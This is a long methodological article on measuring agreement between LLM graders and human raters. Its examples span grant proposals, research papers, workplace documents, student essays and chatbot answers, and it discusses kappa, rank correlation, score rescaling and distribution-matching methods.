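Academic reviewers had scored the proposals from 1 to 6, usually with at least two reviewers per proposal. The best LLM, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored every proposal ten times with slightly different prompts, and the researchers averaged the ten scores. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns show Spearman's rho, averaged over three sets of reviewers.

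| Call | Proposals | Reviewers' scores | Gemma's scores | Rho, Gemma and one reviewer | Rho, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 4.37 (0.82) | 4.70 (0.29) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 4.34 (0.87) | 4.73 (0.31) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 4.27 (0.81) | 4.61 (0.35) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 4.09 (0.83) | 4.86 (0.25) | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Gemma's averages were 0.33 to 0.77 points higher than the reviewers', and its scores varied less than half as much. Some of this narrowness comes from averaging ten scores, which removes random variation. According to the paper, all the LLMs had higher averages and smaller spreads than the reviewers on every call, but its figures include a few exceptions among the smaller models, such as an average of 4.36 for Gemma 3 12B on EPSRC 1 with the shorter prompt.

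Even if Gemma had ranked the proposals perfectly, these differences in spread and average would have limited weighted kappa to about 0.55 on EPSRC 1 and 0.31 on ESRC 2.

Gemma's rho with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its rho with the reviewers' average score was higher, at 0.26, but that isn't a like-for-like comparison with the 0.24 between individuals. Gemma also had less information than the reviewers, who had seen each proposal in full, because the researchers received only two sections of it.

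Gemma compared less well with the members of the funding panels, who scored the shortlisted proposals. Its rho with individual panel members was 0.14, while two panel members had a rho of 0.38 with each other. However, the panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, which probably raised their agreement with each other. The gap may therefore overstate how much better they judge proposals than Gemma does.

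Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau-b, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. Leaving ties aside, this means Gemma would pick the proposal with the higher average reviewer score in 57% to 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### When only the ranking matters

Thelwall and colleagues judged the LLMs only by rank correlation, because funders use the scores to rank proposals. The panels rank proposals without knowing how many will be funded.

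The argument is convincing for proposals within one call but doesn't hold across calls. Reviewers gave ESRC 2 the lowest average of the four calls and Gemma gave it the highest, so a funder that merged the calls and sorted the proposals by Gemma's raw scores would favour ESRC 2.

A fixed pass mark is the other exception. The paper suggests that LLMs could help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. A funder needs only a ranking to reject the bottom tenth, but needs scores on the right scale to reject every proposal scoring below 4.

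If the scores on EPSRC 1 follow normal distributions with the averages and spreads in the table, about 67% of proposals would pass at a mark of 4 using the reviewer average, and more than 99% would pass using Gemma's score. At a pass mark of 5, 22% would pass with the reviewers and 15% with Gemma. A single leniency figure therefore can't describe a grader with a high average and a narrow spread, because such a grader can be too lenient at a low pass mark and too strict at a high one.

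### Shifting and rescaling LLM scores

The usual remedy is to shift and stretch the LLM's scores until they have the same average and standard deviation as the human scores:

corrected score = human average + (human SD ÷ LLM SD) × (LLM score − LLM average)

On EPSRC 1, the stretching factor is 0.82 ÷ 0.29, or 2.8. A Gemma score of 5.0 becomes 5.2, and a score of 4.4 becomes 3.5. Stretching the scores doesn't change their ranking, so rho stays the same.

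A second method, linear regression, multiplies the stretching factor by Pearson's correlation between the two graders. This gives the best straight-line prediction of the human score. The table compares the methods on EPSRC 1, assuming a Pearson correlation of 0.26. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the reviewers' average.

| Method | Average | SD | Error in points |
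|---|---|---|---|
| Raw LLM scores | 4.70 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Shift only | 4.37 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Shift and stretch | 4.37 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 4.37 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Same score for every proposal | 4.37 | 0 | 0.82 |

Shifting and stretching Gemma's scores makes their histogram most like the reviewers', but it produces the largest error because most of the variation in Gemma's scores is unrelated to the reviewers' scores, and stretching magnifies that variation. Regression has the smallest error, but its predictions vary so little that hardly any would fall below 4.

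Stretching Gemma's scores makes it usable for early rejection, because it would then reject as many proposals as the reviewers do, but stretching can't make it good at choosing which ones to reject. With a pass mark of 4, both would reject 33% of proposals. Gemma would reject only about 43% of the proposals that the reviewers rejected, compared with 33% for a random draw. The two would reach the same decision on about 63% of proposals. They agreed on about 68% before stretching, because Gemma passed nearly everything and the reviewers passed two thirds.

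Correcting LLM scores works better when they correlate more strongly with human scores. *Evaluating research quality with large language models*, an earlier paper by Thelwall, tested LLMs on published research and found correlations of about 0.66 with human quality scores. Converting the LLM scores to the human scale by regression made them 31% more accurate than guessing. In the EPSRC example, regression reduces the error by only about 3% compared with giving every proposal the same score.

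A correction also needs human scores from the same kind of material. Gemma's scores were 0.34 points too high on ESRC 1 and 0.77 points too high on ESRC 2. If a funder measured the offset on the first call and subtracted it on the second, the scores would still be 0.43 points too high. The two calls had the same funder and criteria, but the researchers received the ESRC 2 proposals as plain text and converted the ESRC 1 proposals from PDF files, which may have affected the scores.

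### Research papers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers in economics and the social sciences, and publishes their ratings. The experts rate each paper on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, relative to other serious work in the area. Researchers gave LLMs the same criteria and compared the LLMs' ratings with the experts'.

Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Public Research Evaluation*, presented early results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 40 papers. Human overall ratings averaged 74, with a standard deviation of 13, while the LLM's averaged 85, with a standard deviation of 8. Between the human and LLM ratings, rho was 0.67, Pearson's r was 0.43 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, compared with an alpha of 0.52 between human evaluators. The 11-point gap between the averages explains most of the difference between r and alpha. If the averages were equal and the standard deviations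 and r stayed the same, alpha would be about 0.4.

Newer results show a lower rho and a smaller gap between the average LLM and human ratings. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 45 papers. The average rating was 80.6 from GPT-5 Pro and 74.2 from humans. Rho was 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.70. That interval includes the earlier value of 0.67, so the fall may be due to chance.

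*Appendix A — Results*, which accompanies that paper, compares several LLMs on 33 of the papers. The adjusted rho in the next table estimates what an LLM's rho would be with a single evaluator instead of an average, so it can be compared with the correlations between two people. Those correlations come from 27 papers.

| Grader | Average difference from people | Rho | Adjusted rho | Pearson's r | Alpha |
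|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | – | 0.47 | – | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | +5.1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −7.6 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.3 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o mini's average grade was almost exactly the same as the human evaluators', but its rho was the lowest. On the full set of 45 papers, the averages matched just as closely and rho was 0.12. Claude graded the most harshly of the four but had the highest r and alpha. With 33 papers, the differences between the better LLMs could easily be due to chance.

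Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro's ratings are comparable to those of an additional expert. The rank correlations support this, but Pearson's r and alpha don't. On the 45 papers, GPT-5 Pro's adjusted rho was 0.44, and rho between two people was 0.43. Pearson's r was 0.34 for GPT-5 Pro, even against the average evaluator, and 0.57 between two people. On the 33 papers, GPT-5 Pro's alpha was also well below the human level.

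A few large errors probably explain why GPT-5 Pro does better on rho than on r. Its average absolute error was 10.3 points, slightly smaller than the average difference of 11.0 points between two people's grades. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 15.4 points. That is about 1.5 times the average absolute error, whereas normally distributed errors would give a ratio of about 1.25.

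Reinstein and colleagues describe one such case from the early results, a paper that mapped where forests could regrow. The human evaluators rated it 50 on average, and GPT-5 Pro rated it 94. For its methods, the ratings were 25 and 90. Both human evaluators had noticed that information about the outcome had leaked into the data used to predict it. GPT-5 Pro also found this problem when the researchers asked it in a separate chat to look for methodological errors, so its high rating doesn't mean it couldn't detect the flaw.

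Klotzbücher and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Pro rates papers closer to the middle of the scale than people do, and that its offset depends on the criterion. It rated papers 9.6 points higher than people did for logic and communication, but 17 points lower for open science, which covers the sharing of data and code. Each criterion needs its own correction, because subtracting the overall offset of 6.4 points from every rating would move the open science ratings even further below people's.

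LLMs also distinguish poorly among the strongest conference papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three LLMs with human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All three LLMs rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated papers chosen for talks higher than those chosen for posters, but none of the LLMs did. Such LLMs could help screen out weak submissions but be of little use for awarding prizes.

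*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that LLMs rated papers from two earlier conferences higher than humans did, but that the gap was smaller for papers with a human average of 7 or more. Either a narrow spread in the LLM ratings or random error in the human scores would produce this pattern. Some papers with very high human averages happened to get generous reviewers, and a second group of people would probably rate those papers lower. The smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the LLMs were more accurate on good papers.

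A rank correlation doesn't show what an LLM based its scores on. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three LLMs with internal ratings of 58 journal articles from a British university department, averaging 30 scores for each article. The LLM scores had moderate positive correlations with the ratings, whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract.

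Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the LLMs were guessing quality instead of evaluating it, since an abstract can't show whether the research was sound. In a similar result cited in the grant study, Gemma's rho with expert scores for 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994 was 0.33 with only the title and summary as input and 0.24 with the full text. A guess based on an abstract may rank typical papers reasonably well but miss a serious flaw in the methods.

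### A field experiment with contradictory statistics

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested ways of working with an AI assistant among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. In Task A, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI, scored out of 22. In Task B, individuals wrote a response to common concerns about AI, scored out of 20. GPT-4o mini graded each document three times, and the researchers used the median score.

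Eight trained people, working in four pairs, graded a sample of the documents without seeing the LLM's scores. Both members of a pair completed their ratings for 61 documents.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM average | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| Human average | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Rho, LLM and average of the two raters | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa, LLM and first rater | −0.41 | −0.24 |
| Weighted kappa, LLM and second rater | −0.26 | −0.14 |
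| Weighted kappa, first and second rater | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The LLM's scores were higher than the human scores by 4.2 points on Task A and 5.5 on Task B. Across all the documents in the experiment, the LLM's scores had a standard deviation of about 6 on Task A and 3.5 on Task B.

The negative kappas are hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If the researchers used quadratic weights, generous grading can't explain them, because a difference in average grade brings kappa closer to 0 but can't change its sign.

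Rho uses the average of two raters' scores, while each kappa uses only one rater's, but this difference doesn't resolve the contradiction either. If the LLM's scores had a negative Pearson correlation with each rater's scores, they would also have one with the average, which is barely compatible with a rho of 0.79 on the same documents.

Linear weights lead to the same problem, because a negative value would mean that, averaged over the possible pass marks, the LLM tended to pass the documents the rater failed.

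The kappas seem wrong, given the paper's other figures. The text reports an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the human raters but a weighted kappa of only 0.21. The two should be close if the weights are quadratic. If the human scores on Task A varied about as much as the LLM's, a correlation of 0.79 and a gap of 4.2 points would give a weighted kappa of about 0.63. That is close to the table's intraclass correlation of 0.61, though it is unclear whether the 0.61 includes the LLM's scores.

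One possible explanation is that the researchers grouped the scores into a few bands and calculated plain kappa. If a person rates half of the documents low and half medium, and the LLM rates each one a band higher, the two sets of ratings have the same order but never agree exactly, and plain kappa is −0.33. Without bands, a plain kappa of −0.41 is very unlikely, because it would require chance agreement of at least 29%, which is far too high for a scale of about 20 points.

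Alternatively, the software may have treated the scores as text and sorted 9 after 18, so that low human scores counted as high ones. Matching the scores to the wrong documents is a less likely cause, since a random mix-up would give a kappa near 0. Farach and colleagues don't state the weights or the categories, so the cause remains unknown. Until someone recalculates the kappas from the paired scores, the averages and rank correlations are the better guide to this grader.

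The LLM gave full marks to 68% of all Task B documents, which limits the rank correlation. With that many ties, rho could be at most about 0.83 against human scores without ties, even if the LLM never contradicted the human order. The LLM's grades also don't show which of the documents with full marks were better, although the human average of 11.8 suggests there was plenty of room for improvement.

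Farach and colleagues argue that the LLM's higher scores didn't distort their comparison of working methods, because the gap between LLM and human scores didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups. An equal gap in each group would cancel out, but with 61 documents divided between two tasks and two groups, the test could have missed a considerable difference.

### Student essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT and three Llama models on more than 5,000 essays. The essays came from American students in grades 7 to 10 and from university students writing in English as a foreign language. The LLMs received the rubric but no special training, which is how the researchers expect most teachers to use them.

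Agreement with the human scores was fairly weak. Compared with people, the LLMs tended to give higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor errors in grammar or spelling. These differences can cancel out in the histogram. Shifting or rescaling the LLM scores can't correct them, because a short essay and a long one with the same LLM score may need opposite corrections.

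A narrow spread in the LLM's scores could produce part of the same pattern. If short essays are usually poor and long ones usually good, an LLM that avoids extreme scores will overrate short essays and underrate long ones, even if it weighs length and spelling as a person does. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing essays that people scored the same. If the LLM gives lower scores to those with more spelling errors, it probably penalises errors more heavily than the human graders did.

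In the field experiment at Gap, the LLM's scores rose with the length of the document, with a rho of 0.65 on Task A. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about short essays, because the correlation does not take the human scores into account. Longer plans may have been better, and the human raters may have preferred them even more strongly. To find out whether an LLM unduly favours long or short texts, researchers need to relate length to the difference between the LLM and human scores, as Mathew and colleagues did.

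Mathew and colleagues also found that the LLMs' written feedback matched their scores, with more praise for essays that scored higher. This makes the feedback easier to follow, but an LLM's feedback can match its score even when a teacher would score the essay differently.

### Comparing studies that report different statistics

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. In 38 of them, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. In another 22, Pearson's r or Spearman's rho ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Many of the kappas were below 0.70, the usual minimum for automated essay scoring.

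The other five studies met the inclusion criteria, but Li, Chen and colleagues left their results out of the ranges because the studies used different statistics. Three reported an intraclass correlation, one reported coefficients from a related method that separates the sources of variation in scores, and one reported root mean squared error. That error is measured in points, so it depends on the grading scale and can't be compared directly with a kappa.

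When a study reported several statistics, the reviewers recorded only one, choosing weighted kappa if it was available, then r, then rho. This made the results more uniform, but it prevented readers from comparing kappa with correlation within a study, which could have shown whether the LLM misordered the essays or just used the scale differently.

Suppose two studies each report a weighted kappa of 0.40, and in both the LLM's scores vary as much as the human scores. In the first study the averages are equal, so Pearson's r is also 0.40. In the second, the LLM's average is one standard deviation too high, so r is 0.60. Subtracting this offset from the LLM's scores would raise kappa to 0.60 in the second study, but the first has no offset to remove. The two LLMs would look equally good in a review that recorded only the kappas. If the studies also reported the averages and standard deviations,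 a reader could calculate r from kappa.

Li, Chen and colleagues found that the correlations tended to be slightly higher than the kappas, as one would expect. But the two sets of values came from different studies, with different essays, LLMs and human graders, and any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap.

The results varied widely even within studies. One study reported kappas from 0.03 to 0.59 across different LLMs, prompts and datasets, and another reported correlations from 0.05 to 0.83 across LLMs. Some papers published every result and others only the best one, so a high value may partly reflect how many combinations the researchers tried. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore calculated no overall average. They noticed higher agreement with detailed rubrics and on well-known public datasets, but they regard these as impressions because the studies differed in many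 other ways. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the ranges are weak evidence of how well current LLMs grade essays.

The healthcare review mentioned earlier has the same problem. Its correlations varied widely and came from studies with different tasks and experts, so their median doesn't predict the correlation for a new medical task. The median also doesn't show how many of the LLMs graded too generously.

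Neither range shows how close the LLMs came to human-human agreement on the same items. Reviewers could make that comparison, and calculate any of the other statistics, if each study published its paired scores and each human grader's individual scores.

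## Studies with several human ratings of each item

If five people rate an answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, their average is 3, the same as if all five had given it a 3. Studies that reduce the human ratings to an average lose this difference. They can preserve it by using the human judgement distribution, which is the share of raters who gave the item each score. For the first set of ratings, that is 40% ones, 20% threes and 40% fives.

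### Pooled histograms and per-item distributions

Suppose people rate two chatbot answers from 1 to 5. For each answer, half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. An LLM always gives the first answer a 5 and the second a 1. Pooled over both answers, the human scores and the LLM's scores are each half ones and half fives, so the cosine similarity between their histograms is 1.

For the first answer alone, the human shares are 0.5 at score 1 and 0.5 at score 5, while all of the LLM's scores are at 5. The cosine is

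(0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (√(0.5² + 0.5²) × 1) = 0.71

The cosine is also 0.71 for the second answer, and so is the per-item average. The Wasserstein distance is 0 for the pooled histograms. For each answer it is 2 points, because half of the human scores would have to move four points.

A pooled histogram mixes differences between items with disagreement among raters about the same item. If every rater had given the first answer a 5 and the second a 1, the pooled human histogram would have been the same, but the LLM would have matched all of them.

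If every item has equal weight, the average per-item distance is at least as large as the pooled distance for the Wasserstein distance, total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Errors in opposite directions on different items can cancel in the pooled distributions, but not in per-item comparisons. A large pooled distance therefore means that the LLM's distribution must be wrong on some items, but a small pooled distance doesn't rule out such errors.

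In the example, no LLM that gives each answer a single fixed score can have a per-item cosine above 0.71. An LLM that chose between scores of 1 and 5 by tossing a coin would approach a cosine of 1 if it graded each answer many times. Whether an LLM should reproduce human disagreement depends on the task. Raters who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may have real differences of opinion, but if they disagree about whether a summary has the right date, some of them probably made a mistake.

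### How to obtain an LLM's distribution for one item

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can instruct it to reply with only a score, then take the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescale them to add up to 1. Alternatively, the researcher can give the LLM the same prompt many times and count how often it gives each score.

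Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, explain when each method works. Token probabilities are exact and take little compute if the LLM gives its score immediately. If it first writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought), the probabilities apply only to that reasoning, and another run might have led to a different score. The researcher then needs repeated runs, which are less precise. If the LLM gives a certain score half the time, an estimate of that share from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

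Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether token probabilities help an LLM pick the better of two answers. In one set-up, four LLMs scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 9. The researchers then compared the two answers by most likely score (the mode) or by probability-weighted average score (the mean). Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while the other has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The mode is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

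Across all the models, prompts and datasets tested, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88% and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72% to 79%.

Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes were equal on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the better answer had the higher mean 72% of the time. Since a tie counted as half a correct answer, breaking ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 points. A finer scale didn't reduce the ties, as GPT-4o's modes were equal on 20% of the pairs with scores from 1 to 99.

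Chain-of-thought reasoning narrowed the score distributions. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, converted to points on the 1 to 9 scale, was 0.8 without reasoning and 0.3 with it. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of the scores, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Removing reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 73% to 79%, but raised GPT-4o's by less than a percentage point.

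These results don't show that reasoning harms LLM graders in general. Each LLM wrote out its reasoning only once per prompt, and averaging over many runs might have restored some of the spread. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The main experiments didn't test whether the LLMs' distributions resembled human disagreement, because RewardBench has a single correct choice for each pair and the MT-Bench accuracy figures include only comparisons on which all the human raters agreed.

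### The Alternative Annotator Test, step by step

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a six-step procedure that uses several ratings per item to test whether an LLM can replace a human rater.

1. At least three people and the LLM rate a random sample of items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher measures how closely the LLM's score matches the remaining people's scores, and how closely the excluded person's score matches them. For labels, the measure is the share of matches. For numerical scores, it is the root-mean-square difference.
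3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the LLM was at least as close as the excluded person, and the share on which that person was at least as close as the LLM. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the LLM's lower cost. The paper suggests an ε of 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained raters and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
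5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each of the other people, then corrects the p-values for the number of tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of people the LLM beat. The LLM passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts rate 100 items, and we test whether the LLM or one of the experts is closer to the other two experts' ratings. The LLM is closer on 20 items, the expert is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.80. With an ε of 0.2, the LLM beats the expert if its share is significantly above 0.60, the expert's share minus ε. It does, with a p-value of about 0.014. If the LLM has the same record against all three experts, all three wins remain significant after the correction and its winning rate is 1. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is 0.23, so the LLM beats none of the experts and its winning rate is 0.

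A pass justifies using the LLM instead of recruiting another rater of the same kind, for similar items, if the researcher accepts the chosen allowance, ε. It doesn't show that the LLM is better than the people. In this example, each expert was closer more often than the LLM was. To claim that an LLM outperforms people, a researcher should set ε to 0 and compare both with known correct answers.

The allowance has a large effect. In an analysis of four LLMs, all failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed on every dataset except SummEval when ε was above 0.3. With the recommended allowances and no example ratings in the prompt, six LLMs passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. At least one LLM passed on eight of the ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval as a whole, although two passed on samples from SummEval when the prompt included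 four rated examples.

Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested could replace a human rater for features such as the number of colours, but they did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A researcher should therefore test each criterion separately.

The paper recommends three raters because with only two, setting one aside leaves a single person as the standard. Even with more raters, the test rewards consensus. The paper proves that no rater can beat, on any item, a grader that always gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the average. This can produce odd results when raters are polarized. If four people score an answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, then whichever person is set aside, an LLM that gives it a 3 is closer on average to the other three than that person is, even though none of the four thought the answer was average.

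### Items with more than one defensible score

Even several ratings per item may not show that an individual rater was uncertain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where one person considers more than one score reasonable, for instance because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. Most studies use forced choice, where each rater must pick a single answer. Raters can instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, which the paper calls a response set.

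Suppose people must choose one label for a comment, and 30% choose "toxic" while 70% choose "not toxic". If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", then 30% + 0.7 × 30% = 51% of people accept "toxic". A website that removes comments when at least half of people would accept that label should remove this one, but it would keep the comment if it counted only the labels people chose.

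Human raters and LLMs may resolve such doubts differently. An LLM could have the same response sets as people but different forced choices, or the reverse. Guerdan and colleagues proved that response sets can't be inferred from forced choices unless the instructions cover every such case, for example with a "maybe" option for comments that could reasonably be rated either way. Comparing the whole distribution of ratings for each item doesn't solve this problem if the ratings are forced choices.

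To measure the consequences, they had eight LLMs rate items from 11 tasks, ten times per item in each format. They then selected the LLM that agreed best with people on each of several statistics, and tested how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when judged by response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's.

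The 30% figure depends on an assumption about the share of people who would also have accepted the answer they didn't choose. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying this share over the range they had measured for the LLMs. For the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the LLM. The simulations show that forced choice can lead a researcher to pick the wrong LLM grader, but not how often this happens with real raters.

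Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. For researchers who already have forced choices, about 100 items rated both ways were enough in the simulations to estimate the conversion between the two, and selection was almost as good as with full response sets. If only forced choices are available, they suggest the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the LLM's, which heavily penalizes an LLM for giving a low probability to an answer that many people chose. This measure worked nearly as well as response sets until the simulated share reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

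### Agreement on clear and disputed items

An overall agreement figure also combines items that people agree on and items that they don't. In three software engineering datasets, including the Java readability ratings described earlier, He and colleagues separated the two groups. In another of these datasets, six people scored 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a code change. One criterion was how well the message explained the reason for the change, and the table shows Krippendorff's alpha for that criterion. The last column gives the like-for-like human figure, as for the readability ratings.

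| Human scores for the message | Messages | GPT-4 and the human median | Human raters with one another | One person and the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six identical | 85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within one point | 115 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 200 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the disputed messages, GPT-4's alpha of 0.63 is slightly higher than the like-for-like figure of 0.57, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Comparing it with the alpha of 0.40 among people overstates GPT-4's lead.

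Even that comparison favours the LLM on disputed items. Messages are in the last row because the six people's scores for them were far apart, so human agreement there is bound to be low, while GPT-4's scores played no part in the sorting. To correct for this, He and colleagues used three of the raters' scores to sort the messages and the other three's for the comparison. GPT-4's lead then shrank to 0.03.

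The same bias puts the LLM at a disadvantage on the clear messages, where human agreement is 1.00 by definition. Human agreement on those messages was 0.76 when the person in the comparison had not taken part in the sorting, and GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

A dataset of 1,163 summaries of computer code shows the selection effect more clearly. On the summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating for content, while the human figure was about 0. Each summary had only three raters, too few to split into separate groups, so He et al. put one rater in the LLM's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater also appeared to beat the others, by 0.39 to 0.48, which was more than GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead is therefore not evidence that an LLM judges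 disputed items better than people do.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, didn't consistently agree with people more than the older models did. On how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, their alphas were 0.60 to 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. On how well the messages described the change itself, their alphas were 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41. The comparison somewhat favours the older models, because earlier studies chose them and their prompts for performing well on the same data. Alpha also falls when a grader is consistently strict or lenient, so these figures don't show that the newer models rank the messages worse.

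He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. For each item, they calculate the average distance in points from the human ratings for the LLM, for a random scorer and for the people themselves. Then

score = weighted sum of (random distance − LLM distance) ÷ weighted sum of (random distance − human distance)

A score of 0 means the grades are no better than random, and 1 means they are as close to people's ratings as people's ratings are to one another. An item's weight is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if the human distance is larger. If all five scores are equally common overall, an item with ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. The disputed half of the commit messages had 17% of the weight on the criterion in the table. GPT-4 scored 0.87 there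 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76.

An LLM can score above 1 without being a better judge than people. If three people give an item 4, 4 and 3, the average difference between two of them is 0.67 points. An LLM that gives it a 4 differs from them by only 0.33 points on average, because it chose the most common score. Several LLMs scored close to or above 1 on code readability, where the human ratings were only slightly closer together than random ones. He and colleagues warn against ranking LLMs on such data.

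### Methods that bring LLM distributions closer to human ones

An LLM's score distribution for an item reflects the model's uncertainty, which may be quite different from the disagreement among human raters. Researchers can correct the probabilities after the model produces them or change how it produces them.

Bridge, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, corrects the ratings of any LLM, including one available only through a company's interface. It first converts the LLM's probabilities for an item into a single number. A statistical model, fitted to a small set of items that people have rated, then predicts the human ratings from that number. For a yes-or-no question, the number is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the LLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the number is 2.2. If the human ratings show that the LLM is overconfident and the number should be halved,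 the corrected probability is 0.75.

The model can also include features such as the length of an answer. The coefficient for length then estimates, with a confidence interval, how much more the LLM favours long answers than people do. Measuring this difference is useful because people may like long answers too, so removing the LLM's whole preference for length could make its grades less like theirs.

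In tests with six LLMs on two sets of chatbot answers, Bridge improved accuracy and calibration and lowered the Kullback-Leibler divergence from human ratings. However, its basic model uses the same cutoffs between scores for every item, so it can't predict that people will agree on a 3 for one answer and split between 1 and 5 on another.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) instead changed the LLM's internal calculations. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The method adds a small correction to this list at one layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A simple formula, trained on individual human ratings, calculates the correction for each item from the LLM's own numbers, so new items need no human ratings.

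They tested the method on 14 sets of ratings with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the LLM and human distributions for each item. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and can be at most 0.83 here.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Unmodified LLM | 0.565 |
| Best correction of the output probabilities | 0.377 |
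| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Retraining the LLM on human distributions | 0.338 |
| Internal correction calculated from each test item's own human ratings | 0.179 |

On 13 of the 14 sets, Human-Residual Steering had the lowest distance of the methods that leave the model's own parameters unchanged. Results were similar for three other LLMs. Retraining worked slightly better but adjusted about 88 times as many numbers. The method in the last row requires the ratings that the LLM is supposed to predict, so it can't be used in practice, but it shows that a correction at one layer could in principle do much better.

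Correcting the output probabilities, without steering, accounts for 0.188 of the 0.213 reduction in distance from the unmodified LLM. Part of the reduction may come from learning which scores are common overall. For SummEval's consistency ratings, most of which are fives, the distance fell from 0.77 to 0.21 with the best output correction and to 0.16 with steering. The main comparison lacks a baseline that predicts the pooled human distribution for every item, which would show how much of the gain comes from learning the overall distribution alone.

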